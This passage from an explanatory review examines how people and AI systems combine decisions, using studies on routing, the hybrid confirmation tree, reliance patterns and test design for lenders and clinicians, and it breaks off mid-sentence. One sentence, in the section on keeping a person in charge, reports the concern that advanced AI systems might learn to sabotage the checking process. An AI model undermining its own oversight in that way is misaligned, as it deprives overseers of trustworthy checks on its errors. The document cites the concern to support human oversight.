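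Bean's participants were also reading about somebody else's symptoms. People who are in pain themselves might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models are also old by 2026 standards. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. That is the company's own figure, and more questions do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

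### Background knowledge before the advice

Sometimes a novice lacks only the one fact needed to catch an AI's error. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, a participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and found the error. Someone who knew the size of the board could have caught it immediately.

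The tuberculosis patient is in a similar position, because he doesn't know about scars from healed infections. Before giving any result, the screen could show this message: "An old infection can leave a mark that looks like a new one. Have you ever had tuberculosis?" He would learn why his history matters, and his answer would supply the missing fact. If the result came first, he might already have accepted the diagnosis by the time he read the question.

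There is little direct evidence that such introductions improve decisions. The Kannada and tutoring experiments both began with one, and participants still missed many of the AI's errors. Neither study compared people with and without the introduction, so it may have helped. An introduction probably works best when knowing one fact is enough to make the decision, and less well when the task requires practiced judgment.

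### Whether explanations teach

Ordinary AI explanations seem to teach novices little, even those who use the AI every day. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, suggest that this is partly because the explanations don't address the mistake the person was about to make. They propose explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made.

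Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons Pilates suits her. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely human choice with a simple model trained on other people's unaided answers, then used GPT-4 to put the differences into words.

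The 628 participants judged 5 cases alone, then 14 with or without help, then 5 more alone. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14. The results in the table are adjusted for how well participants did on the first 5 cases.

| Help with the 14 cases | Correct during those cases | Correct afterward, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
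| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the likely human choice did significantly better afterward than people who saw ordinary explanations. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had help. People who saw ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than people who practiced without AI.

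The benefit was small, however. A difference of 8 percentage points on five questions is less than half a question per person. The researchers tested people right after the practice cases, so they don't know whether the gain lasts. The gain was larger among people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking.

Contrastive explanations didn't protect people from wrong advice, which they followed about 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Those who gave their own answer first followed it 59% of the time, although answering first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people were especially persuaded by an explanation of why their own choice was worse. Such explanations also left people feeling less competent and less in control. Asking for an answer first may therefore help less if the AI then explains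 why that answer is worse.

How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so a lender would have to test its trainees on cases without the AI rather than ask them whether they are learning. It should also take the teaching examples from past loans with known outcomes, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision teaches the wrong lesson. An example might read, "Many trainees would refuse this applicant because he was out of work last winter. He works in construction and has been rehired every spring for six years."

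### When a novice should not be able to override the AI

In the exercise experiment, people would have done better if they had always followed the AI. It was right on 10 of the 14 cases, while people who used it were right on about 8. The published averages imply that they corrected roughly 0.6 of its four errors but rejected or missed 2.7 of its ten right answers.

If tests on real cases show the same pattern, and better explanations and prompts don't change it, the designer should consider letting the AI's answer stand. This is reasonable only if the AI has the relevant facts the novice knows and someone more skilled can catch a disastrous error. The chatbots in Bean's study met neither condition. They often lacked key symptoms, and even when they had them all, they recommended the wrong action in more than 40% of cases.

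A novice who cannot override the AI can still keep other powers. A trainee loan officer might be unable to approve an application that the AI refuses, but still be able to correct an outdated income figure or send the case to a senior colleague. Unlike the trainee, patients keep the final decision, because they have the right to refuse treatment however accurate the AI is. The system can still prevent them from changing the estimated probability of a disease.

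Taking away the override has drawbacks even where it raises accuracy. The few errors that trainees would have corrected go uncorrected, including those in unusual cases that nobody thought to design a question for. If a large local employer closes, the AI may keep approving its former workers, while a trainee who knows about the closure can only refer them one at a time. Trainees also get less practice at deciding, and the lender stops learning how good their judgment has become.

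The lender can avoid part of this loss by having trainees record their own decisions before they see the AI's, even though the trainees' decisions don't affect the loans. Once the outcomes are known, the lender can check who was right when a trainee and the AI disagreed, and let the trainee override the AI on the types of loan where she was usually right.

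## Dividing or combining decisions when explanations are not enough

If a loan officer records a decision before seeing the AI's, the lender has two independent judgments. It can combine them by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI. It can also assign each application to either the officer or the AI, change the model, or let the AI decide alone. Each option works under different conditions, and the lender can check most of them by having officers judge old loans without the AI.

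### Two people and an AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

On a yes-or-no question, asking a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI gives the same result as a majority vote among all three. At least one person always agrees with the final answer.

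Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Then:

accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where only the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where only the first person is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the AI. If both people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right in 64% + 12.8% + 12.8% = 89.6% of cases.

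The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the AI alone only if the two people together are more reliable than the AI. By the formula, this happens when the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. If each person is right 80% of the time, their individual odds are 4 to 1, so the tree beats any AI with odds below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. If each is right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 69%. Real limits are usually lower because people tend to make some of the same mistakes.

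### The tree compared with AI advice

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people and used their unaided judgments to calculate what the tree would have decided, so nobody used the tree in a live setting.

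The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average. In five of the datasets, the same people judged cases with and without AI, so the researchers could sort them into thirds by unaided accuracy. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first person AI advice.

| First person's skill | Low-skilled tiebreaker | Medium-skilled tiebreaker | High-skilled tiebreaker | Average |
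|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 | +8.0 |
| Medium | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 | +3.2 |
| High | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 | +1.9 |

The tiebreaker's skill matters a great deal. With a low-skilled tiebreaker, the tree did worse than AI advice whoever went first. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers for junior ones, since the senior staff would spend time only on disputed cases. Some of the gain in such pairs must come from adding a skilled person, because the comparison gave AI advice to the first person alone. A fairer test would also let people with AI advice refer difficult cases to a senior colleague.

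The tree's advantage comes from how it handles disagreements. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed on about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13. The figures below, calculated from the published rates, show how many of these cases ended with the right answer.

| | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
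| Tiebreaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

People with advice mostly kept their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often. This helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, but the tiebreaker also accepted more of its errors. The tree is risky when the person's main job is to catch rare but disastrous AI errors.

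Explanations did not change the results much. Four of the datasets also included people who had seen explained advice, across 16 conditions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results were on the fake hotel reviews, where people, and therefore tiebreakers, were barely better than chance.

The main drawback is that some cases need a second person. The tree used an average of 1.20 to 1.49 people per case, depending on the task, so a lender with 1,000 applications would need between 200 and 490 second opinions. The tree would save work for an organization that already has three people vote on each case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found that the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than such a vote and was up to 10 points more accurate.

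Both results warrant some caution. *Beyond AI advice* reports gains over people with AI advice. Where those people did worse than the AI alone, the tree narrowed the gap but may not have closed it. A live tiebreaker would know that the case had caused a disagreement, which could make them more careful or lead them to guess which answer was the AI's and defer to it.

### Sending each case to a person or the AI

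Routing gives each case to either a person or the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended for most chest X-rays. Usually, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, and a person decides the rest. For this to help, people have to be more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found such cases in fact-checking. An AI fact-checker and people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict. The people could do their own research.

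The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of about five or six people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a significant improvement on the AI alone. The researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. Still, a range of thresholds improved accuracy, and the same threshold worked again with ratings collected later.

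Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help for the people who judged the difficult sentences. Only one, a list of search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw the AI's verdict and reasons did much better than unaided people when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong.

Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when routing was combined with the quotations. Part of that increase may be due to practice, because the researchers collected the assisted ratings later and let earlier participants return. In a further round, when people were much better at the task, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were alone. A team that uses routing should therefore retest whether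 its assistance still helps as its staff improve.

### Why routing failed on a wider set of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human answers came from more than 420 lay people. The researchers excluded one set of questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right, which left 1,586 for the routing analysis. They set the routing thresholds on 40% of these and tested them on the other 952.

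The best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. That is about four more correct answers out of 952, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result doesn't prove that routing is useless.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have gained about nine percentage points. Hemmer and colleagues would call this possible gain the inherent potential. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of it. The table shows how this study differs from the fact-checking one.

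| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed tasks (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |
| Best routing without AI help | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In fact-checking, people did better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. They still did worse on the mixed tasks, much like the participants in Zhang's income experiment. GPT-5-mini's confidence was also a poor guide to where people could help, because it was often similar for right and wrong answers. On questions about deception, using its confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones was no better than chance.

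A rule based on the type of case might work better. In one test of deception, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In a fact-finding test, people did well on questions that a single search could answer, and the AI did well on those that required several steps. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterward, so the patterns need testing on new items.

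They also tried to help people with the items on which the AI was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which was about as accurate as the AI. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting answers the AI would have given anyway.

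Another method broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered those the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. With only 122 test items across all the tasks, neither figure is reliable. The method did not help with detecting deception, probably because dividing up a decision can remove the question people were needed to answer. For a conversation that included gardening advice, the AI wrote smaller questions about the gardening and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

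The study's negative result comes from lay people working with one model. Experts might have done much better on the science questions.

### Changing the AI's mistakes

If people can't catch the AI's errors, a developer may be able to change which errors it makes. One way is to train the model and the routing rule together, so that the model concentrates on cases people find hard. VentureBeat's *Microsoft chief scientist humans and AI work better together than alone* describes a method of this kind, which researchers tried on classifying galaxies and on detecting cancer in CAMELYON16, a set of tissue images. For the galaxies, they reported that loss, a measure of error, fell by 21% to 73%.

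A simpler change is to move the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this on Stall Catchers, a website where volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in the brains of mice and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The researchers simulated three AI assistants that had equal overall accuracy but differed in how often they missed stalls and raised false alarms.

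The volunteers were better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones. They gained from an AI that missed few stalls but raised more false alarms, because they could see when a supposedly stalled vessel was flowing. Suppose two AIs each make 20 errors, and volunteers catch 60% of false alarms but only 20% of missed stalls:

| | Missed stalls | False alarms | Errors that volunteers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
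| AI that raises few alarms | 15 | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| AI that raises many alarms | 5 | 15 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

The second AI is no more accurate than the first, but 10 errors remain instead of 14, as long as volunteers don't wrongly reject more of its correct answers.

Novices improved but remained less accurate than the AI, while highly skilled volunteers usually kept or improved their accuracy. Volunteers about as accurate as the AI varied most and were strongly affected by the tuning. These differences make it hard to choose one setting for a mixed group. A lender whose trainees miss risky loans and whose veterans refuse too many good ones might need two settings. It would also have to consider the cost of each kind of error, because a setting that suits users' perception may still produce more of the expensive mistakes.

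### Giving the model what only the person knew

When people correct the AI because they have a fact it lacks, the developer can try to add that fact to the model. The first step is to find out which facts matter. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, built a tool for finding them in text, based on the same idea of a signal's value as their earlier work on house prices and deepfakes. ComplLLM is a language model trained in four steps:

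1. A language model reads many documents, such as radiology reports, and lists the findings they mention.
2. It marks which findings appear in each document.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each set of findings improves the best possible decision once the existing recommendation is known.
4. The researchers train ComplLLM to pick out the findings with the most added value. It gets no reward for a finding that isn't in the document.

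Because of the third step, ComplLLM should leave out a medically important finding, such as an enlarged heart, if an image model has already taken it into account, whereas an ordinary summary would include it.

In an experiment on content moderation, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They always saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group, while the majority view of all raters counted as correct. People were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% when they also saw ComplLLM's signals. Showing a stronger model's direct prediction instead of the signals didn't help (48.2%), although the prediction contained more useful information. People may find it easier to use a specific point they had overlooked than a second recommendation. But accuracy with the recommendation alone was no better than guessing, so the gain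 may be smaller for people who know the task well.

Guo and colleagues also showed the tool's findings from radiology reports to a cardiologist and an internist. Both thought most of the findings made medical sense, but in one case the tool had missed a history of heart problems that the cardiologist considered relevant. The tool also discards findings that appear too rarely in the training documents, although an expert may contribute just such rare facts.

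A lender could run such a tool on its officers' notes. If the tool found that "rehired every spring" predicts repayment among applicants the AI refuses, the lender could add a field for seasonal work to the model. The lender would need written notes, known repayment outcomes and someone to keep filling in the field. The tool can't detect what officers notice but never write down. If the new field improves the model, officers will have less to add, so the lender should then measure their contribution again.

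### Letting the AI decide, with sampled review

When people are rarely right in cases where the AI is wrong, or those cases can't be identified in advance, having people check every case takes time and may reduce accuracy. In Xu's study, the routing rules left between 93% and 99% of items with the AI, which is close to full automation.

An organization that automates a decision still needs to know when the AI gets worse. It can have people judge a random sample of cases, preferably before they see the AI's answers. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 200 will contain about 10 errors. That is enough to notice if the error rate doubles or triples, but not if it rises from 5% to 6%. Detecting rare errors requires much larger samples. Reviewers must check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a kind that affects one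 case in 1,000.

A reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer 80%, and their errors are independent. In a sample of 200 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree on about 46, and the AI will be wrong in only about 8 of those. The organization should therefore check disagreements against the eventual outcome or with a panel of experts before changing the model. It should also review extra cases where a mistake would be serious or where the applicant looks unlike anyone in the training data, but keep these separate from the random sample when estimating the error rate.

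Sampled review measures errors without correcting most of them. It suits decisions that people can reverse or appeal, such as a refused credit card, much better than an emergency diagnosis. There is little direct evidence comparing it with the other options here, so the case for it rests mainly on evidence that people add little on some tasks.

### Choosing from the measured errors

The table matches the results of an unaided test to the option that they favor.

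| What the test shows | Option to try | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| People are more accurate than the AI when its confidence is low | Route by confidence | The gain holds on cases that weren't used to set the threshold |
| People and the AI are similarly accurate and err on different cases | Hybrid confirmation tree | Skilled tiebreakers have time for 20% to 50% of cases |
| People easily catch one kind of AI error but miss the other | Retune the model | Most users share this weakness, and the extra errors are affordable |
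| People are right because of a fact the model lacks | Add the fact to the model | Someone records it reliably |
| People are rarely right when the AI is wrong, or nothing predicts when they are | Automate, with sampled review | Mistakes are tolerable and open to appeal |
| People are more accurate overall, and the AI rarely corrects them | Let people decide alone | The result still holds after the model improves |

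A lender can compare ways of dividing or combining decisions on the same past loans if two officers have judged each loan independently. Suppose the AI is right on 850 of 1,000 loans. On the 100 loans where it is least confident, the AI is right on 55 and the first officer on 70, so routing those loans to the officer gives 865 correct decisions. Alternatively, the first officer and the AI could both judge every loan, with the second officer deciding when they disagree. If both are right on 720 loans, and the second officer is right on 140 of the 190 they disagree on, this method gives 860 correct decisions. Routing needs 100 human judgments and the second method needs 1,190, so routing is the better choice here unless the lender has another reason to want a person's judgment on every loan.

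### Reasons to keep a person in charge

A lender may want an officer involved for reasons other than accuracy. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable, and that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. The confirmation tree fits both points well, since every outcome has the support of a person who judged the case independently.

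But an officer who approves 300 AI decisions a day and can't recognize the wrong ones doesn't control them just by signing, and she takes the blame for errors she had no real chance to prevent. If the law requires a human decision, the organization should give that person the time, information and authority to overrule the AI. It may have to accept somewhat lower accuracy as a result.

The tree also keeps people in practice, an advantage that its accuracy figures don't measure. If the organization automated every decision instead, it might end up with fewer people who could review the system's decisions or take over if it failed.

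Jain and colleagues give further reasons for having people check the work of AI systems. An AI that is better on average may still fail unexpectedly on particular problems. Advanced systems might learn to sabotage the checking process, so a second AI may not be a trustworthy check on the first. When the question is what people want, the correct answer depends on human preferences, which change. Similarly, a lending model can estimate how likely an applicant is to default, but it can't determine how much risk the lender should accept to give people with a poor credit history another chance.

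None of these reasons requires a person to decide every case. People can set the acceptable risk, investigate complaints and suspend the system when its errors increase. A lender that automates its approvals could give one named manager the power to stop the automation, and let any refused applicant ask for a decision from an officer who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

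## Testing whether the interface improves decisions

A lender can use past loans to compare ways of dividing the work between officers and the AI, but it can only learn whether officers decide better with the finished screen by watching them use it. It has to compare their final decisions with the ones they would have made alone and the ones the AI would have made alone.

### A test protocol

The lender could run the test in seven steps:

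1. Recruit the loan officers who will use the system, and score each of them on about 50 past applications without the AI.
2. Choose other past applications with known outcomes, which neither the officers nor the AI have seen before. Include extra AI errors if there would otherwise be too few.
3. Run the AI on these applications and record how often it is right by itself.
4. Have the officers record a decision on each application before they see anything from the AI.
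5. Then show one of three things at random: the AI's recommendation, the recommendation with its explanation, or just the application again. Record the final decision and the time it took.
6. For another random set of applications, show the screen as it will look in daily work, without asking for a decision first.
7. Compare the final decisions with the officers' first decisions and with the AI alone. Do this separately for cases where the AI was right and wrong, and for officers with high and low scores in step 1.

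People sometimes change their minds when they look at an application a second time. If everyone had the AI's help for that second look, the lender would credit all such changes to the AI.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) follows much of this plan. The researchers asked 21 endoscopists in five countries to diagnose 504 growths in the bowel from short videos, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The correct answers came from laboratory analysis of the tissue. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data, and they calculated that the sample was large enough for their main questions.

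The statistical model accounted for differences in the endoscopists' skill and in how hard the growths were to diagnose, and it estimated the AI's effect separately for right and wrong advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. An endoscopist who was right 75% of the time alone would therefore be right about 91% of the time with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. The session without the AI's diagnosis always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

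### How recording a first judgment changes behavior

Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice shows which decisions the AI changed, but it can also change how they use the advice. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) tested this with clinicians. Radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. For half of the scans, they saw the AI's answer together with the scan, and for the other half they saw it only after recording their own answer. In a second experiment, 44 cardiologists and trainees read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), and each person used only one of the two orders. The AI was simulated, and it was 80% accurate on the scans and 70% accurate on the ECGs.

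*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports these results again. Radiologists were right 84% of the time when the advice came with the scan and 77% when they had to judge first. For the ECGs, the figures were 82% and 66%. The 2023 paper suggests that clinicians who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it, even when the AI correctly disagrees.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The ECG experiment compared different people, and those who saw the advice immediately never gave an unaided answer, so we can't check whether the two groups were equally skilled. On the knee scans, the order seems to have made little difference unless the AI's answer came with a heatmap. According to the 2023 paper, radiologists who judged first were right on 73% to 80% of scans with heatmaps, depending on their expertise, compared with 83% to 86% when everything appeared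 together. None of these smaller comparisons was statistically significant.

Cabitza and colleagues had expected the opposite result, based on earlier studies of lay people, including the meal experiment. A lender therefore can't assume that having officers decide first will make their decisions better or worse. If officers won't record a first decision in everyday use, a test that always requires one may make them look more stubborn than they would be at work. The set of applications in step 6 is meant to detect this.

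Reverberi's design avoids the problem by collecting unaided judgments weeks earlier, but people don't always give the same answer twice. When the endoscopists' first diagnosis and the AI's were both right or both wrong, the final diagnosis switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right 5% of the time. On the knee scans, where the AI's answer came immediately after the first diagnosis, this happened 1% of the time. Most of the extra changes probably come from judging the case a second time rather than from the AI.

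### Eight possible outcomes

A test that records the first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision sorts cases into eight groups, because each of the three can be right or wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these groups reliance patterns. The last column gives their counts for the knee scans that radiologists judged before seeing the AI's answer.

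| First judgment | AI | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
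| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 |

Some of the names are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that the radiologist switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. "Detrimental self-reliance" is the most common form of underreliance, in which someone keeps a wrong answer even though the AI has the right one.

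The counts add up to 1,548 judgments. The radiologists' first judgments were right 76% of the time, the AI was right 80% and the final decisions were right 77%. The radiologist, the AI or both were right in 95% of cases.

### Human correction

Campagner and colleagues prove a simple condition for complementary team performance. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision never changes an answer they agree on. The team is then more accurate than either member alone exactly when human correction holds, meaning that the person is right in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with them against the AI.

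The team's decision can differ from the AI's only where the person overrules it. The team gains one correct answer over the AI each time the person is right to overrule it, and loses one each time the person is wrong to. If the gains outnumber the losses, the team beats the AI, and therefore also the person, who was less accurate than the AI. If the person is the more accurate of the two, the same reasoning applies to the cases in which they switch to the AI's answer.

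The radiologists kept their own answer against the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of these cases, or 46%. Human correction therefore failed. They also changed 12 answers on which they and the AI agreed, 11 of them for the worse. The team's total compared with the AI alone was:

(202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46 correct answers

The first bracket covers disagreements between the person and the AI, and the second covers agreements. The general version of Campagner and colleagues' result includes the second bracket, so an evaluator doesn't have to assume that people never abandon an answer they share with the AI.

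The condition is arithmetic, so it holds for both simple and advanced AI systems, as long as the decision has two possible answers. It isn't a method for getting people to overrule the AI at the right moments. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be measured only once the correct answers are known, so users can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the current case.

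Human correction is still useful for monitoring a system after its launch, because the lender only has to follow up on cases where an officer overruled the AI. If fewer than half of these overrides were right, they are lowering accuracy. The lender can check only the loans that an officer approved against the AI's advice, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

### Why the radiologists did worse than the AI

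The radiologists knew enough to improve on the AI. It was wrong in 306 of the 1,548 cases, where a case is one radiologist judging one scan. The radiologists' first judgments were right in 223 of those 306 cases, and they kept 202 of these correct judgments after seeing the AI's wrong answer. But they missed most of the chances to correct their own mistakes with the AI's help. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer in only 46 of 284 cases.

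Participants mostly stuck with their first answer, whatever the AI's answer was. They kept 91% of their correct judgments when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 84% of their wrong judgments when the AI was right, so the 91% doesn't show that they were good at spotting the AI's errors. To beat the AI, they would have had to accept its correct answer 93 times instead of 46 while rejecting its wrong answers just as often. Trusting it more in every case could at best have raised their accuracy to the AI's 80%.

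Combining the judgments differently might have used more of this knowledge. Cabitza and colleagues calculated in 2025 that 87% of the final answers would have been right if a second radiologist, working without AI advice, had settled each disagreement, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. On the ECGs, the same rule would have been right only 63% of the time, less often than the AI alone, because the readers were too often wrong.

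### Problems with the MRI data

The total of 1,548 judgments doesn't match the original description of the experiment. The 2023 paper reports that 12 radiologists each judged 120 scans before seeing the AI's answer, which makes 1,440 judgments. The 2025 paper reports 14 radiologists, which would make 1,680. Fourteen radiologists could have produced 1,548 if some didn't finish their questionnaires, but this is a guess.

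The accuracy figures also conflict. The 2023 paper reports that radiologists with AI support did significantly better than the AI alone. That claim covers both orders of presentation, but even for radiologists who judged first, the paper's figures average about 81%, compared with 77% in the later counts.

The acceptance rate would still be low if the total were corrected. Even if all 108 extra judgments were rejections of correct advice, the radiologists would have accepted only 46 of 176 correct answers, or 26%. But in that case human correction would hold, by 202 to 130. The example therefore demonstrates the method well but is only weak evidence about radiologists.

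Another limitation is that the knee study used a simulated AI. The person and the AI were both wrong about 5.4% of the time, close to the 4.7% expected if their errors had been unrelated. A real AI may make errors on the same scans that radiologists find hard. In Reverberi's study, which used a real AI, both were wrong in 13% of cases, twice as many as unrelated errors would produce. At least one member was right in 95% of cases in the knee study, but that figure may be lower with a real AI.

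### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the same analysis to seven datasets. Three come from a large survey of European clinicians, who watched short endoscopy videos and judged bleeding risk, small-bowel inflammation, or ulcerative colitis activity. The AI was real in the spine and bowel-growth studies and simulated in the other five. The last three columns in the table are calculated from the published counts.

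| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Correct AI answers accepted | Correct own answers kept | Person right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | 46% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | 59% |
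| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | 79% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | 83% |

"Accepted" counts only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and "kept" counts only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The team did better than either the person or the AI alone in the last three studies. The person was at least slightly more accurate than the AI in those three, while the AI was more accurate in the four studies where the team failed to beat both. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The three successes were also the only studies in which people were right more than half the time when they overrode the AI.

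Some of these results are firmer than others. The shortfall for small-bowel inflammation is only 21 correct answers out of 4,480, which could easily be chance. The spine study has the largest gain but the fewest judgments, 288, and its description differs between two papers. The 16 orthopedists and 18 images in the 2025 paper match that total, but the 7 orthopedists and 12 images in the 2026 paper would give only 84 judgments. The ECG counts add up to 840, twice the 420 expected if 21 readers each judged 20 ECGs once, probably because each reader answered again after seeing an explanation.

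### Is there a "dominance trap"?

Campagner and colleagues conclude that the four failures show a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They warn that users who rely too much on the AI have fewer chances to correct it.

The counts don't fit this account well. In all four failures, people kept at least 84% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer less than half the time. Their main problem was underreliance. The radiologists in Agarwal's study, who worked with a real AI, also gave its predictions too little weight.

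The inflammation and colitis studies show this more clearly because they came from the same survey and both used a simulated AI. In both, participants accepted 34% of the AI's correct answers. They kept slightly fewer of their own correct answers in the colitis study, yet the team succeeded in that study. The main difference was that the person was right in 55% of disagreements with the AI about colitis, compared with 43% of those about inflammation, so the same reluctance to switch helped in the colitis study and hurt in the inflammation study.

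A stronger AI therefore makes human correction harder even if people behave as before, because a larger share of their overrides will be mistakes. It might also make people less watchful over time, and the long-term studies of radiologists and endoscopists give some reason to worry that it does. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people the same cases with AIs of different accuracy, and see whether those using the stronger AI catch a smaller share of its errors.

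The two explanations call for different remedies. If people defer too much to the AI, a designer might add a step that slows them down, such as requiring them to make their own judgment before they see its advice. But if people already ignore good advice, an extra step could make the problem worse.

### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points at the usual 5% level of significance. When it compares two sets of answers to the same cases, only the cases in which exactly one of the answers is right provide evidence of a difference. The number of judgments needed is approximately:

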